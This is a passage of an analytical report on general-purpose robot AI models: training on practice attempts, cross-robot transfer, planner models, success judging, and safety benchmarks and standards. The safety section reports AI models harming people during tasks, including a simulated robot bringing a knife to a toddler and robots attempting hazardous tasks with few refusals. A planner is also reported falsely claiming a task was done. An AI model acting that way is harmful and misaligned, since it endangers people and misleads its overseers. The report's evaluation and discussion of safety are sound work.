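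A raw score can mislead, because it depends on how hard the situation was. A bottle that is already slipping will rarely end up in the carrier, so even a good rescue may score poorly. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each action chunk only with chunks from other attempts that began with a similar camera image. For a chunk starting at time t₀, they added up the scores R over the next 1.8 seconds:

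G = Σ γ^(t − t₀) R(oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later moments less weight. They labelled the chunk "positive" if G was in the top 30% of the comparison group and "negative" otherwise. A failed attempt can contain positive chunks, such as a clean grasp before the robot dropped the plate.

The team added the label to the training data alongside the instruction and fine-tuned the model on all the data. They labelled every human demonstration positive. The model learned to associate each label with better or worse ways of moving. When they ran the robot again, the researchers always gave the model the positive label, which steered it towards the better ones. They repeated the whole process once, restarting from the original model each time and adding the new attempts to the old data.

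The success rate rose in both rounds on all three tasks. The table shows the rates before any practice and after the second round, each from 100 attempts. It also shows the results of the same procedure on the open model π0.5.

| Task on the Unitree G1 | On-Device, demonstrations only | On-Device, after two rounds | π0.5, demonstrations only | π0.5, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a box | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
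| Insert a bottle in a cup carrier | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Pass a plate from hand to hand and set it down | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

On the plate task, failures fell from 47 in 100 to 4. The team also tried a simpler method that kept only the best 30% of whole attempts. It did about as well on the two easier tasks but still failed about 16 times in 100 with the plate. Both methods used the same number of practice attempts, so much of the difference probably comes from what the model learned from failures.

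The robot also did things that no operator had shown it. It turned the box with its fingers to make it easier to grasp, and it tried again after failing to insert the bottle. π0.5 often carried on with an empty hand after dropping something.

Chen and colleagues attribute On-Device's lead to its broader training before it was adapted to the G1. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in design and size. Another passage of the paper lists π0.5 at 46% on both the bottle and the plate, which doesn't match the table, but π0.5 is far behind On-Device on either set of figures.

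How well the 96% would hold up with other starting layouts is uncertain. The researchers tested the plate task from just five layouts and the bottle task from ten. They reused these layouts in every round, and the test attempts became training data for the next round. By the final test, the training data included about 40 attempts from each of the five plate layouts. Reusing the layouts made the comparison between rounds fair, but it also meant that the robot was tested on layouts it had already practised. Holding back a few layouts until the end would have shown whether it could pass plates from positions it hadn't trained on.

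Practice also takes time. At a minute and a half per attempt, including the reset, 100 attempts take 2.5 hours, so two rounds add five hours per task to the two hours of demonstrations. No one has to steer the robot during practice, but someone has to reset the scene and be ready to stop the robot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such practice is costly and carries safety risks.

### A task that the robot had no recordings of

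The method would take far less work if a robot needed no demonstrations of its own. When Physical Intelligence presented its VLA π0.7 in April 2026, it claimed that robots needed none for some tasks. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that a robot folded shirts although the company had never collected laundry-folding data on it.

The folding data came mostly from a light two-armed robot that sits at one edge of a table. The test robot was a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table. All the arms have simple two-fingered grippers. On the light robot, operators often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. The model evidently did more than copy the recorded movements, because with the UR5e it lowered the gripper straight down onto the cloth, which suits the longer arms better.

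π0.7 gets more information than an ordinary VLA. Besides the instruction, it can receive the next step in words, a rating of how well and how fast to work, and pictures of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate image model draws these pictures. For shirt folding, it can draw the UR5e's own grippers holding the cloth, so the VLA has a target that already fits the new arms. The model also folded shirts without the pictures, but less well.

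The ratings work much like CLIFT's labels. Physical Intelligence marked each recorded attempt for quality and mistakes, then trained π0.7 on the clumsy and failed attempts as well as the good ones. When running the robot, the company asked the model for top quality with no mistakes. This lets the developers use recordings they would otherwise have to throw away.

As a baseline, the researchers asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts by steering the UR5e. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience across the company's robots, but none had folded a shirt with this one. Each got three tries, with no warm-up.

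| Shirt folding on the UR5e | Average progress | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated pictures | 85.6% | 80% |
| Expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

These results are impressive because cloth is difficult to handle and the arms are awkward to steer. However, the model was compared with people using unfamiliar equipment, not with people folding shirts by hand, and the operators would probably have improved with an hour's practice. The samples are also small. If the model also had 30 attempts, an 80% score would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

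Ai and colleagues also compared π0.7 with its predecessors on simpler tasks. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well at setting a table on a robot that had no data for that task, when several other kinds of robot had supplied it. For putting a bag in a backpack, the data came only from the large UR5e pair and the test was on the small robot. π0.6 and π0.7 still did well, but π0.5 did very poorly. The robots differed most when the task was putting a shirt in a bag, with data from the small two-armed robot and a test on a single UR5e arm. The small robot holds the bag open with one arm and puts the shirt in with the other. A single arm can't do that, so π0.7 reached in from above, and it clearly beat both older models.

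In all these tests, the model's training data already included the robot. Physical Intelligence had trained π0.7 on recordings of the UR5e doing other tasks, including the backpack task, but not folding a shirt. The shirt-folding test shows the same kind of transfer that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini Robotics 1.5, though with a harder task and clearer success rates.

The model's training on UR5e recordings may explain a disagreement with the Qwen-RobotManip results. Alibaba's team found that transfer improved greatly when its model output the movement of the end effector instead of joint angles. Ai and colleagues found little difference between the two with their earlier models and used joint angles for π0.7. A model trained on many UR5e recordings has already learned what the arm's joints do, so it gains less from a description of movement shared across robots.

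Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates often exceed 90% on tasks it has trained on, but range from 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot. They also acknowledge that it is hard to be sure a task is really new, because something like it may appear under another name in such a large collection of data.

Even so, the practical value could be large. In the cost example, a company with ten tasks could record them all on cheap, light arms that are easy to steer, then run them on its industrial robots. It would still need enough recordings of each industrial robot doing any task at all for the model to learn how that robot moves.

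### What was new in each test

The tests differ in whether the model had controlled the robot before and whether it was given recordings of that robot doing the task.

| Test | Robot new to the model? | Recordings of that robot doing the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First On-Device, seven tasks | Presumably not | Fewer than 100 demonstrations, probably per task | About 68% |
| On-Device 2 on SO101 and Dexmate | Yes | Yes, measured in hours per task | 53.3% and 75.6% |
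| First On-Device with CLIFT on the Unitree G1 | Almost certainly | Two hours of demonstrations and 200 practice attempts per task | 96% to 100% |
| π0.7 folding shirts on the UR5e | No | None | 80% |

No test tried the model on a new robot without recordings. The closest thing to an estimate is On-Device 2's performance with the least data, when it succeeded 6.7% of the time on the SO101 and 24.4% on the Dexmate. It would presumably have done no better with no data at all, so a company that plugged in either robot and gave it an instruction should expect it to fail most of the time.

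The evidence supports a useful but modest version of the "any robot" claim for two-armed machines. On-Device 2 can learn at least some tasks on a new pair of arms, and it learns them much better than its predecessor did. But the results come from three platforms that the company chose itself, a small sample of the two-armed robots on the market.

The evidence is much weaker for robots with other shapes. The G1 is the best example, because it has legs and three-fingered hands and the model had probably trained only on ALOHA. But the tasks took place at a table, and a separate controller, already trained for the G1, kept it upright, so the On-Device model only learned to use a new upper body.

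Version 2.5 is meant to learn faster, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026), but learning new tasks faster on Apollo 2 would not necessarily make the model easier to adapt to a different robot. None of the adaptation tests involved a four-legged robot, a drone or a vehicle.

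## The planning model that directs any robot

Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, has directed a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a pair of arms. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, fetches a popcorn snack on request. The planner can work with such different bodies because it never has to compute joint angles. It is less dependable at judging whether a step has worked, which it has to do on every robot.

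### Why plans transfer more easily than movements

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, treat a planner and a VLA as two linked policies. In a slightly simplified form:

l ~ π_planner(l | o, I)
a ~ π_VLA(a | o, l)

Here I is the person's request, which the planner uses to write the short instruction l. The other symbols are as before. Only the second line contains numbers for joints. "Put the toy in the box" is a sensible instruction for both Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo, although the two robots move quite differently to carry it out.

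ER 2 can also write text that gives the position of a point in an image or calls a software function. A point on a watering can's handle is correct for any robot using that image, whatever its hand looks like. The overview *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a rival model, Embodied-R1, that also uses pointing as an interface that doesn't depend on the robot's body.

The planner controls each robot by calling that robot's functions, which the developer lists with a name, a description and the inputs for each. Google's *Task orchestration* gives an example with two functions, one that moves an arm to a position at one of two heights and one that opens or closes the gripper. When asked to put a blue block in an orange bowl, the model finds both in a photograph and makes nine calls: open the gripper, move above the block, lower the arm, close the gripper, lift the arm, move above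 the bowl, lower the arm, open the gripper and lift the arm.

The robot in this example is only a program that prints each command and always reports success. The example shows that the model can put the calls in the right order, but not that a real gripper would have held the block. For a real robot, the developer has to write the functions, which handle most of the work that depends on the robot's body.

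### Tidying a room, step by step

Suppose someone asks Apollo 2 to put the toys in the box and the watering can on the lower shelf. Google's *Robotics with streaming* explains how a developer could set this up. One function, `navigate`, walks the robot to a named place. Another, `run_instruction`, can pass a sentence to the VLA, and a third, `send_message`, lets the robot speak to the user.

The planner uses the request and the camera image to work out the steps. It might first call `navigate` to reach the rug, then `run_instruction` with "pick up the red toy". Google tells developers to mark physical actions as blocking, which makes the model wait for one to finish before it starts another.

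New video alone doesn't trigger a response from the model, so the developer's program sends a "heartbeat" about once a second, with the latest image and a short written prompt that requires a decision. If the step is going well, the model acknowledges this and waits. If the step is complete, it calls `run_instruction` with the next step, and if the whole job is done, it tells the user.

The planner receives at most one image a second and can miss a slip that happens between images, so the VLA has to correct small slips itself. The planner handles larger failures, such as a toy that has rolled under the sofa. It can repeat the instruction, choose another toy or use `send_message` to ask the person for help. The developer should limit the number of attempts, because a planner that keeps misjudging the same step could repeat it indefinitely.

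### What ER 2's scores mean

Google DeepMind tested several of the abilities this job requires. All the results below are the company's own, from Hansen and Xu's announcement.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progress classification | Sort video frames into five levels of completion | 57.4% correct, better than earlier versions and competing models |
| Moment finding | Find when an event happens in a video | 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds, close to much larger models at four times their speed |
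| Success detection | Judge from images or video whether a task succeeded | Highest accuracy of the models compared |
| Instrument reading | Read ten types of instrument, including rulers, thermometers and digital displays | Highest accuracy of the models compared |
| Directing a robot | Give instructions to a real VLA, a simulated one or a person steering the robot | Better than ER 1.6 in all three |

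Tests in which a person steers the robot help separate planning errors from execution errors. A skilled operator can carry out most sensible instructions, so failures in these tests are more likely to come from the planner than from poor physical execution.

The 57.4% score is well above the 20% expected from random guessing, but the model still chose the wrong level more than two times in five. Many of the errors may have been between neighbouring levels, which would do little harm halfway through a task. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't be enough to determine when a robot should stop, because the top level covers everything from 80% to 100%. A trash bag with a loose knot and one with a tight knot could both be at that level. The measure is better suited to detecting that a robot is stuck, for example if it stays at the second level for a minute.

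Moment finding is closer to what the robot needs. An error of 0.96 seconds hardly matters when a can is already standing on a shelf, but a robot pouring coffee at 30 ml a second would add about two tablespoons by stopping that late. Finding the moment may also be easier in a test than during a job. In the example in Google's *Video understanding*, the developer uploads a finished recording, so the model can use what happened after the moment it is looking for. A robot deciding when to stop pouring has only the images up to that point.

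Frequent checking also raises the risk of stopping a step too early. Suppose the model wrongly decides that a step is finished in 1% of its checks. With one check a second and independent errors, the chance of at least one premature stop in a 30-second step is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. Requiring two "finished" verdicts in a row would reduce this to about 0.3%. But real errors are seldom independent. For example, a hand that hides a light bulb in one image usually hides it in the next.

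### Independent tests of judging success

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested how well 13 models could tell whether a robot had succeeded. They used 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Their main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised) / 2

A model that always answers "success" scores 0.50. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The test didn't include ER 2. That model is based on the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). ER 2 may well do better, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

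The models did well when they could judge the result from which object had moved, but badly when the result depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", even with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points, so some of the difficulty was that the important detail was small.

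This could be a serious problem for some of the tasks that Google DeepMind advertises. Hansen and Xu give tightening a light bulb as an example of a task that ER 2 can verify, but whether the bulb is tight depends on contact that the hand may hide. Version 2 of the VLA screwed in a bulb on 36% of attempts. If a planner recognised 60% of successes and 60% of failures, it would correctly mark 0.36 × 0.6 ≈ 22% of all attempts as finished and wrongly mark 0.64 × 0.4 ≈ 26%, so more than half of its "finished" verdicts would be false. ER 2's actual rate for bulbs could be much better, and a force sensor or switching on the lamp would help.

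A judge trained for one kind of robot may solve much of the problem for that robot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model on 52,598 records and reported 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new recordings of the SO101 arm. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on a FailBench source that used the same type of arm. The two tests used different recordings, so the gap is only a rough measure of the benefit of training. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse across the study's sources than the general models they were built from. A specialised judge may therefore have to be retrained for each new robot, which would remove some of the advantage of a planner that works with any robot.

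FailBench included only arms with two-fingered grippers working at tables. It doesn't show how well models judge the work of humanoids or five-fingered hands.

### Two robots on one job

Google DeepMind has also demonstrated ER 2 coordinating Apollo 2 and a Franka Duo. The idea is to divide a job between robots with different strengths. For example, Apollo 2 could collect toys from the floor and put them on a table, where the Franka Duo could pack them into a box.

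The robots can coordinate in ordinary language, so neither robot's planner needs data on how many joints the other robot has. In Google's sample code, `send_message` can address the user or another robot, such as "duo". After putting down a toy, Apollo 2's planner could send the Duo's planner a message that the toy is ready. The Duo's planner would then find the toy with its own camera, instruct its VLA to pack it, and reply when the table is clear.

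Robots can also pass mistakes to each other in their messages. If Apollo 2's planner wrongly reports that the toy is on the table, the Duo may look there while the toy is still on the floor. Directions such as "left" are ambiguous when two robots face each other. Physical handovers are harder still, because both robots must control their grip at the same moment, and a planner that receives one image a second is too slow to manage that.

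The published evidence for this ability is the demonstration. Hansen and Xu give neither a success rate for the shared job nor a comparison with one robot working alone. The July results for the VLA suggest reliability would be a problem. If a job needed Apollo 2 to pick up an object from a table (68.4%) and the Franka Duo to complete one general pick-and-place task (74.2%), the pair would finish about 51% of the time without retries. Parada writes that teamwork can finish a job faster, but the release post gives no times.

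### When the planner helps

Hu and colleagues did the most detailed study of planners and VLAs. They did the work at Google DeepMind, so it isn't independent, but it compares the parts of the system more carefully than the product announcements do. They used Gemini 2.5 models as planners and versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device as the VLA, mostly on a simulated ALOHA robot. For each type of simulated task, they tested five examples, with 200 attempts at each.

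The simple planner looked at the raw image and issued a new instruction at fixed intervals. The best planner reasoned before answering, checked whether each step had succeeded, and used notes from earlier attempts.

| Task | VLA alone | With simple planner | With best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, such as putting a banana in a bowl | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Several steps | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
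| Indirect instructions, such as "the sourest fruit" | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Fruit placed on matching plates by a real ALOHA | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The planner helped most with long tasks, as one would expect if the VLA can do each step but can't organise them. The simple planner added nothing to short tasks. The best simulated system also had an unfair advantage, because the simulator supplied data on which objects were touching. In a separate comparison on long tasks, this information raised success from 38.8% with images alone to 52.4%. The real ALOHA robot didn't have this information, so its result is more relevant to a buyer, though it comes from only five trials.

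A larger planner didn't reliably do better than a small one when both reasoned before answering. The choice of VLA mattered much more. When the researchers fine-tuned a small VLA on demonstrations from the simulator, its success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They think it became worse at following instructions, including slightly reworded ones. A planner writes its own instructions, so it needs a VLA that can handle different wordings.

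A company adapting On-Device 2 to a new robot could fine-tune it on a few tasks, get good results with the exact instructions in its recordings, and then find that ER 2 can't direct it. Recording each task with several wordings of its instruction would probably help.

Hu and colleagues also added errors to the program that checked for success. An error rate of 10% raised success slightly. At higher rates, false reports of success reduced success sharply, probably because the planner moved on too early. Missed successes did less damage, but the simulated errors were independent from one check to the next, and real ones may not be.

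Other groups have found similar gains. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a planner that chooses between specialised VLAs and receives progress reports while they work. On three tasks with a real Franka arm, success rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. The researchers had also trained the VLAs to follow the planner's calls, so the gain can't all be attributed to the planner.

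A robot may need memory more when tidying a room than when working at a table, because it can't see the toys already inside a closed box. Hu and colleagues found that a longer record of the current attempt made little difference when every object was in view. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a written record helped a planner keep track of stages and skip fewer steps.

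### Planning without an action model

A capable enough planner might not need a VLA. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let general AI models steer robot arms with small commands that each move the gripper one step, turn it, open it or close it. After each command, the model looks at the result and chooses the next one. A separate program for each robot converts the commands into motor control, and the team reports that this worked on different robots without fine-tuning the largest models.

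This makes it much easier to connect another arm, because someone only has to write a new conversion program. But commands for moving a gripper don't describe how to coordinate 22 finger joints or keep a humanoid upright. Choosing one small step at a time is also likely to be slow, although the system can group steps when the gripper is far from its target.

In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten general models using the commands or skills that each test environment provided. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 70.1% of the planning tasks but only 44.0% of the tasks that required controlling an arm or gripper. OpenAI's Astra scored highest on planning, at 80.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on manipulation, at 47.8%. ER 2 wasn't tested, but the results support leaving movement to a specialised model for now.

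Stopping too early was again a problem. All ten models failed all eight tasks that involved sitting down. In seven of those tasks, Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 cm of the target and gave the command to sit, but the simulated body never ended up properly seated. In one case, the model reported that it was seated and stopped.

### Where the body still matters

A planner can produce a sensible list of steps that the robot can't carry out. A full watering can may look the same as an empty one but be too heavy for a small arm, and a distant shelf may be out of the arm's reach. Google's two-function example doesn't include information about how far the arm can reach or how much it can lift.

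Obstacles are a related problem. Huang and colleagues asked models to draw paths for moving objects through 56 scenes. Gemini 4 Argon started and ended the path in the right parts of the image in 45 scenes, but 16 of those paths missed the required start or end region in three dimensions. In *APIVOT*, Jin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to picture the result of a step before choosing it, so that it could check for free space and collisions. In kitchen tasks, this helped most where space was tight.

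Developers can build some of a robot's limits into its functions. A `navigate` function can refuse a route with stairs, and an arm function can reject a point outside its reach. Show-Harness blocks such movements in each robot's conversion program. It also helps if the function reports why it refused. A planner that receives "out of reach" can move the robot closer, but one that receives only "failed" may just try again.

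Other limits show up only when the robot tries a task. Hu and colleagues had a model summarise ten earlier attempts at each task as short notes on what the VLA could and couldn't do. With those notes, success on long tasks rose from 52.4% to 60.0%. The notes fit the planner to a particular robot without changing the planner's parameters. However, they describe one VLA on one body, so a different robot would need its own.

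## Safety when one model controls many kinds of machine

Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the model alone to keep a robot safe. Even the best general AI models it tested in 2025 broke a robot's stated physical limits in more than a third of test scenes. The company has since reported improvements, but it still tells customers not to use its planner for safety-critical work. Sharing one model among many robots makes safety harder because the model has to judge what each body can safely do, and a single fault can appear in every robot that runs it.

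### Three layers of protection

If someone steps into Apollo 2's path while it is carrying the watering can to the shelf, three layers of protection apply. The first is the machine itself, which can limit the force of its motors and has an emergency stop that overrides the model's commands. The second is collision avoidance, software that calculates where each part of the robot will go and slows, stops or diverts it if something is in the way. The third is the model's judgement of what is dangerous.

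Some hazards depend on what the objects are, and only the third layer can deal with those. For example, putting a dripping can on the lower shelf is dangerous if there is a power strip there, even when the robot moves gently and touches nobody. Force limits and collision software wouldn't prevent that accident.

In Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company sorts its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational ones, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. How much a second layer helps therefore depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the first:

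P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If two safety layers each miss one hazard in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss one hazard in 10,000. If the second layer instead misses half of the hazards the first misses, both will miss one in 200. A laser scanner and a neural network probably fail for different reasons. But the planner and the vision-language-action (VLA) model both come from Gemini, so an object that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other.

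### Why a shared model makes judgement harder

The same command can be harmless on one robot and harmful on another. Take a command to move the hand forward at half a metre a second. A small arm does this by stretching out, while a humanoid may do it by walking. If the hand hits someone, a simple model that treats the person's body as a spring gives the peak force:

F = v √(μk), where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

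Here v is the speed, k is the stiffness of the part of the body that the robot hits, m₁ is the moving mass of the robot and m₂ is the mass of that body part. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, uses a model of this kind and gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with 3 kg of moving mass would exert about 130 newtons on the chest, and a 70 kg humanoid walking into it would exert about 400. The specification's limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, so only the arm stays below it.

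The planner's "stop" function also has to work differently on each kind of body. An arm fixed to a table can lock its joints. A humanoid would fall over if it cut the power to its legs, possibly onto someone nearby, so it has to reach a stable posture first.

A fault in a shared model can affect every robot that runs it. If 1,000 robots run the same checkpoint and it mistakes a glass door for an open doorway in low evening sun, every one of them could make that mistake in that light. Robots running many unrelated models might have as many accidents in total, but the accidents would be less likely to happen all at once, for example on the day after an update. On the other hand, Google DeepMind could correct a fault in a shared model once and send the new checkpoint to everyone. Customers with fine-tuned copies would probably have to fine-tune and test again.

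### What ASIMOV-2.0 asks

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's benchmark of how well AI models judge physical danger. It is based on injury reports from American hospital emergency departments and on safety rules modelled on standards for industrial robots. AI models turned this material into written scenarios, pictures and short videos, and people labelled the correct answers.

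| Part | Size | What the model has to do | Results of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the likely injury and its severity, and judge whether a proposed action would help | 92.3% average accuracy on the type of injury, but at best 74% on the effect of the action |
| Video | 287 clips | Spot the danger and find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of clips |
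| Constraints | 164 pictures, each with a rule about the robot | Point to the objects that the robot may handle | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The constraints part matters most for a shared model because it tests reasoning about a particular robot's physical limits. Under one rule, the robot can carry 10 kg in each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift more than 20 kg. The model must estimate weights from a picture and point only to objects that fit the rule. Under another rule, the robot has a simple clamp that can't hold objects whose off-centre weight would make them swing round. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers when tested on the clamp rule.

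Every model had a violation rate of at least 30%. The shape and type of the gripper accounted for the most violations, about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.1's and a fifth of GPT-5's. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included too little about the limits of robot hardware.

In the scoring, pointing at one forbidden object counts as a violation even if every other point is correct, but a model that refused to point at anything would get a perfect score. Pointing at a heavy box is also less dangerous than lifting it, and a robot with a working torque limit would fail to lift the box.

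The models date from around September 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how today's models perform. In the same paper, the team fine-tuned Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on only 200 more pictures with rules. It learned to list every object, mark whether each one satisfied the rule and only then point. Reinforcement learning then penalised it for pointing at forbidden objects. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model in the comparison, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy, and its written reasoning became half as long. However, the team made the training and test pictures in the same way, so the gain may be smaller with real cameras and unfamiliar rules.

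This approach suits a model that controls many robots. The model receives each robot's physical limits as written instructions, so a new robot needs a new list of rules rather than a new model. But the list has to be complete, and the model has to follow it.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 made significant gains in following safety instructions and beat both ER 1.6 and other leading models. The text of their announcement doesn't give the rate at which ER 2 still breaks a rule, which a robot's owner would need to know.

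### Judging a danger and acting on it

A model that answers questions about hazards correctly may still create hazards when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but in simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

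The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rate in real homes would be different. None of the models was Google's. The comparison is still useful because the models and situations were the same both times, and because ASIMOV-2.0 had found a similar weakness a year earlier. All the model families it tested recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and rather less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that works from a camera will probably be less safe than its results on written tests suggest.

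In RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September 2026, researchers repeatedly asked three models to carry out five hazardous tasks with real two-armed robots. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reported 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. A trial without a refusal didn't necessarily end in harm, since a robot may be too clumsy to finish a dangerous task. But clumsiness is poor protection, and it will protect people less as the models become more dexterous.

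### ASIMOV-Agentic and the planner as gatekeeper

Every instruction to the VLA passes through the planner, which can decline to send dangerous ones. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced along with version 2, tests whether a planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it tests whether the planner keeps watching the surroundings.

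A good planner would refuse to put the watering can on top of the power strip. If there were two cans and the person hadn't said which one, it would ask. It would also recognise that a Franka Duo bolted to a table can't take the can to another room. This last judgment depends most on the robot's body, since Apollo 2 could easily carry out the same request.

Neither July announcement gives scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2, the results on agentic safety and uncertainty are in a separate safety technical report. Parada's claim that ER 2 is the company's safest robotics model refers to the tests of rule-following and human proximity, not to ASIMOV-Agentic.

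A planner can't be judged by its refusal rate alone, because one that refused everything would score 100%. False alarms matter a great deal when danger is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one call in 1,000 is unsafe, and the planner stops 95% of unsafe calls and 2% of safe ones. In 10,000 calls, it would stop nine or ten unsafe ones and about 200 safe ones. About 95% of its refusals would be mistakes, and workers who saw that every day might start overriding it.

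*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark of language models directing a humanoid near people, tested five safety rules that each depend on a measurable threshold. Most models failed a rule that required them to slow the robot down by the right amount. The paper recommends that ordinary software enforce the speed limit and the rules that have clear triggers, and that a separate watchdog program break off endless loops of function calls, which could leave a robot unresponsive. The researchers have yet to run the full set of physical tests on the Unitree G1, but the advice makes sense anyway, because a speed limit is one line of code and there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

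### Stopping for people, and what a safety rating requires

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. In the text, they don't give the number of trials, the stopping distance or how often ER 2 missed a person. Parada describes stopping when someone comes too close as a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work with people, but meeting such a standard takes much more than showing that the robot can stop.

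Google DeepMind acknowledged this when it described the same ability in version 1.5, calling the feature part of its ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It does not claim a safety rating for ER 2 in either July announcement.

A safety rating applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor that detects a person to the circuit that stops the motors. Jindal and colleagues name two standards that classify how reliable these functions must be. IEC 61508 uses Safety Integrity Levels, and ISO 13849-1 uses Performance Levels, which run from a to e. Performance Level d, a common requirement for the protective stops of industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers typically meet it with two separate channels, so that a single fault can't disable the stop, and with automatic checks that find faults before they cause harm.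 They must also show that one cause is unlikely to disable both channels, and that they developed the software under a controlled process.

Testing alone could hardly show that a neural network is this reliable. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below λ, a tester needs a run without failures of

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Testing for a failure rate of one in a million hours would take three million hours, or about 340 years with one robot. A fleet of 340 robots could finish in a year. But in 2026 Google DeepMind replaced its main vision-language-action (VLA) model after less than four months, and a new checkpoint could have new faults.

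Even a network that misses only one approaching person in 1,000 would fail about once every 1,000 hours if someone approached once an hour, which is a thousand times too often. Its errors also differ from those of a worn-out switch, because the network may miss a crouching person in dark clothes every time. A second copy of the network would miss them too, so adding it as a second channel would not help in such cases.

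Delay is a further problem. ER 2 receives at most one image a second, and the distance a person covers before the robot stops is

d = v × (t_image + t_decision + t_stop)

Safety standards for machinery usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the planner's next image is a second away, and the decision and the stop each take half a second (invented figures), a person walks 3.2 metres before the robot stops. A laser scanner that reacts in a tenth of a second would cut this to just under a metre, even if the robot still takes half a second to stop. A factory would therefore do better to leave the protective stop to a safety-rated scanner. The planner could handle gentler precautions, such as pausing when someone approaches with a loaded trolley.

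*The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a commentary on robot safety, argues that more training data can't make a robot fail safely, and that safe failure depends instead on the physical layer and on interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from moving while, for example, a gate is open. It is right that training can't guarantee safe failure. But no interlock would have stopped the simulated robot from bringing the toddler a knife, since it could do so slowly, gently and without a collision. A robot in a home needs both physical safeguards and training against such actions, but only the physical safeguards currently come with a safety rating.

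Google DeepMind's conditions of use are more cautious than its advertising. In the model card for ER 2, the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Read literally, this excludes much of what a humanoid might do around people. The company also says it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot, and it makes users responsible for operating them safely, regardless of who is legally liable.

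### Steering around hazards in version 2.5

Stopping is safe, but a robot in a busy room might spend most of its day standing still. For version 2.5, Google DeepMind also measured how often a robot finished its task safely with obstacles or people around. Parada reported that, in the company's own evaluation, safe completion rose by 33% around obstacles and by 43% near people.

If these gains are relative, the earlier model completed tasks safely in at most 75% of attempts around obstacles (100 / 1.33) and 70% near people (100 / 1.43). If they are percentage points, both limits are lower. Some of the other attempts may have been harmless failures, such as stopping halfway.

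A system can avoid a hazard without stopping if it changes the action chunk before the robot carries it out. One well-known method uses a cost C, which rises as any part of the robot gets too close to something it shouldn't touch:

a′ = a − η ∇C(a)

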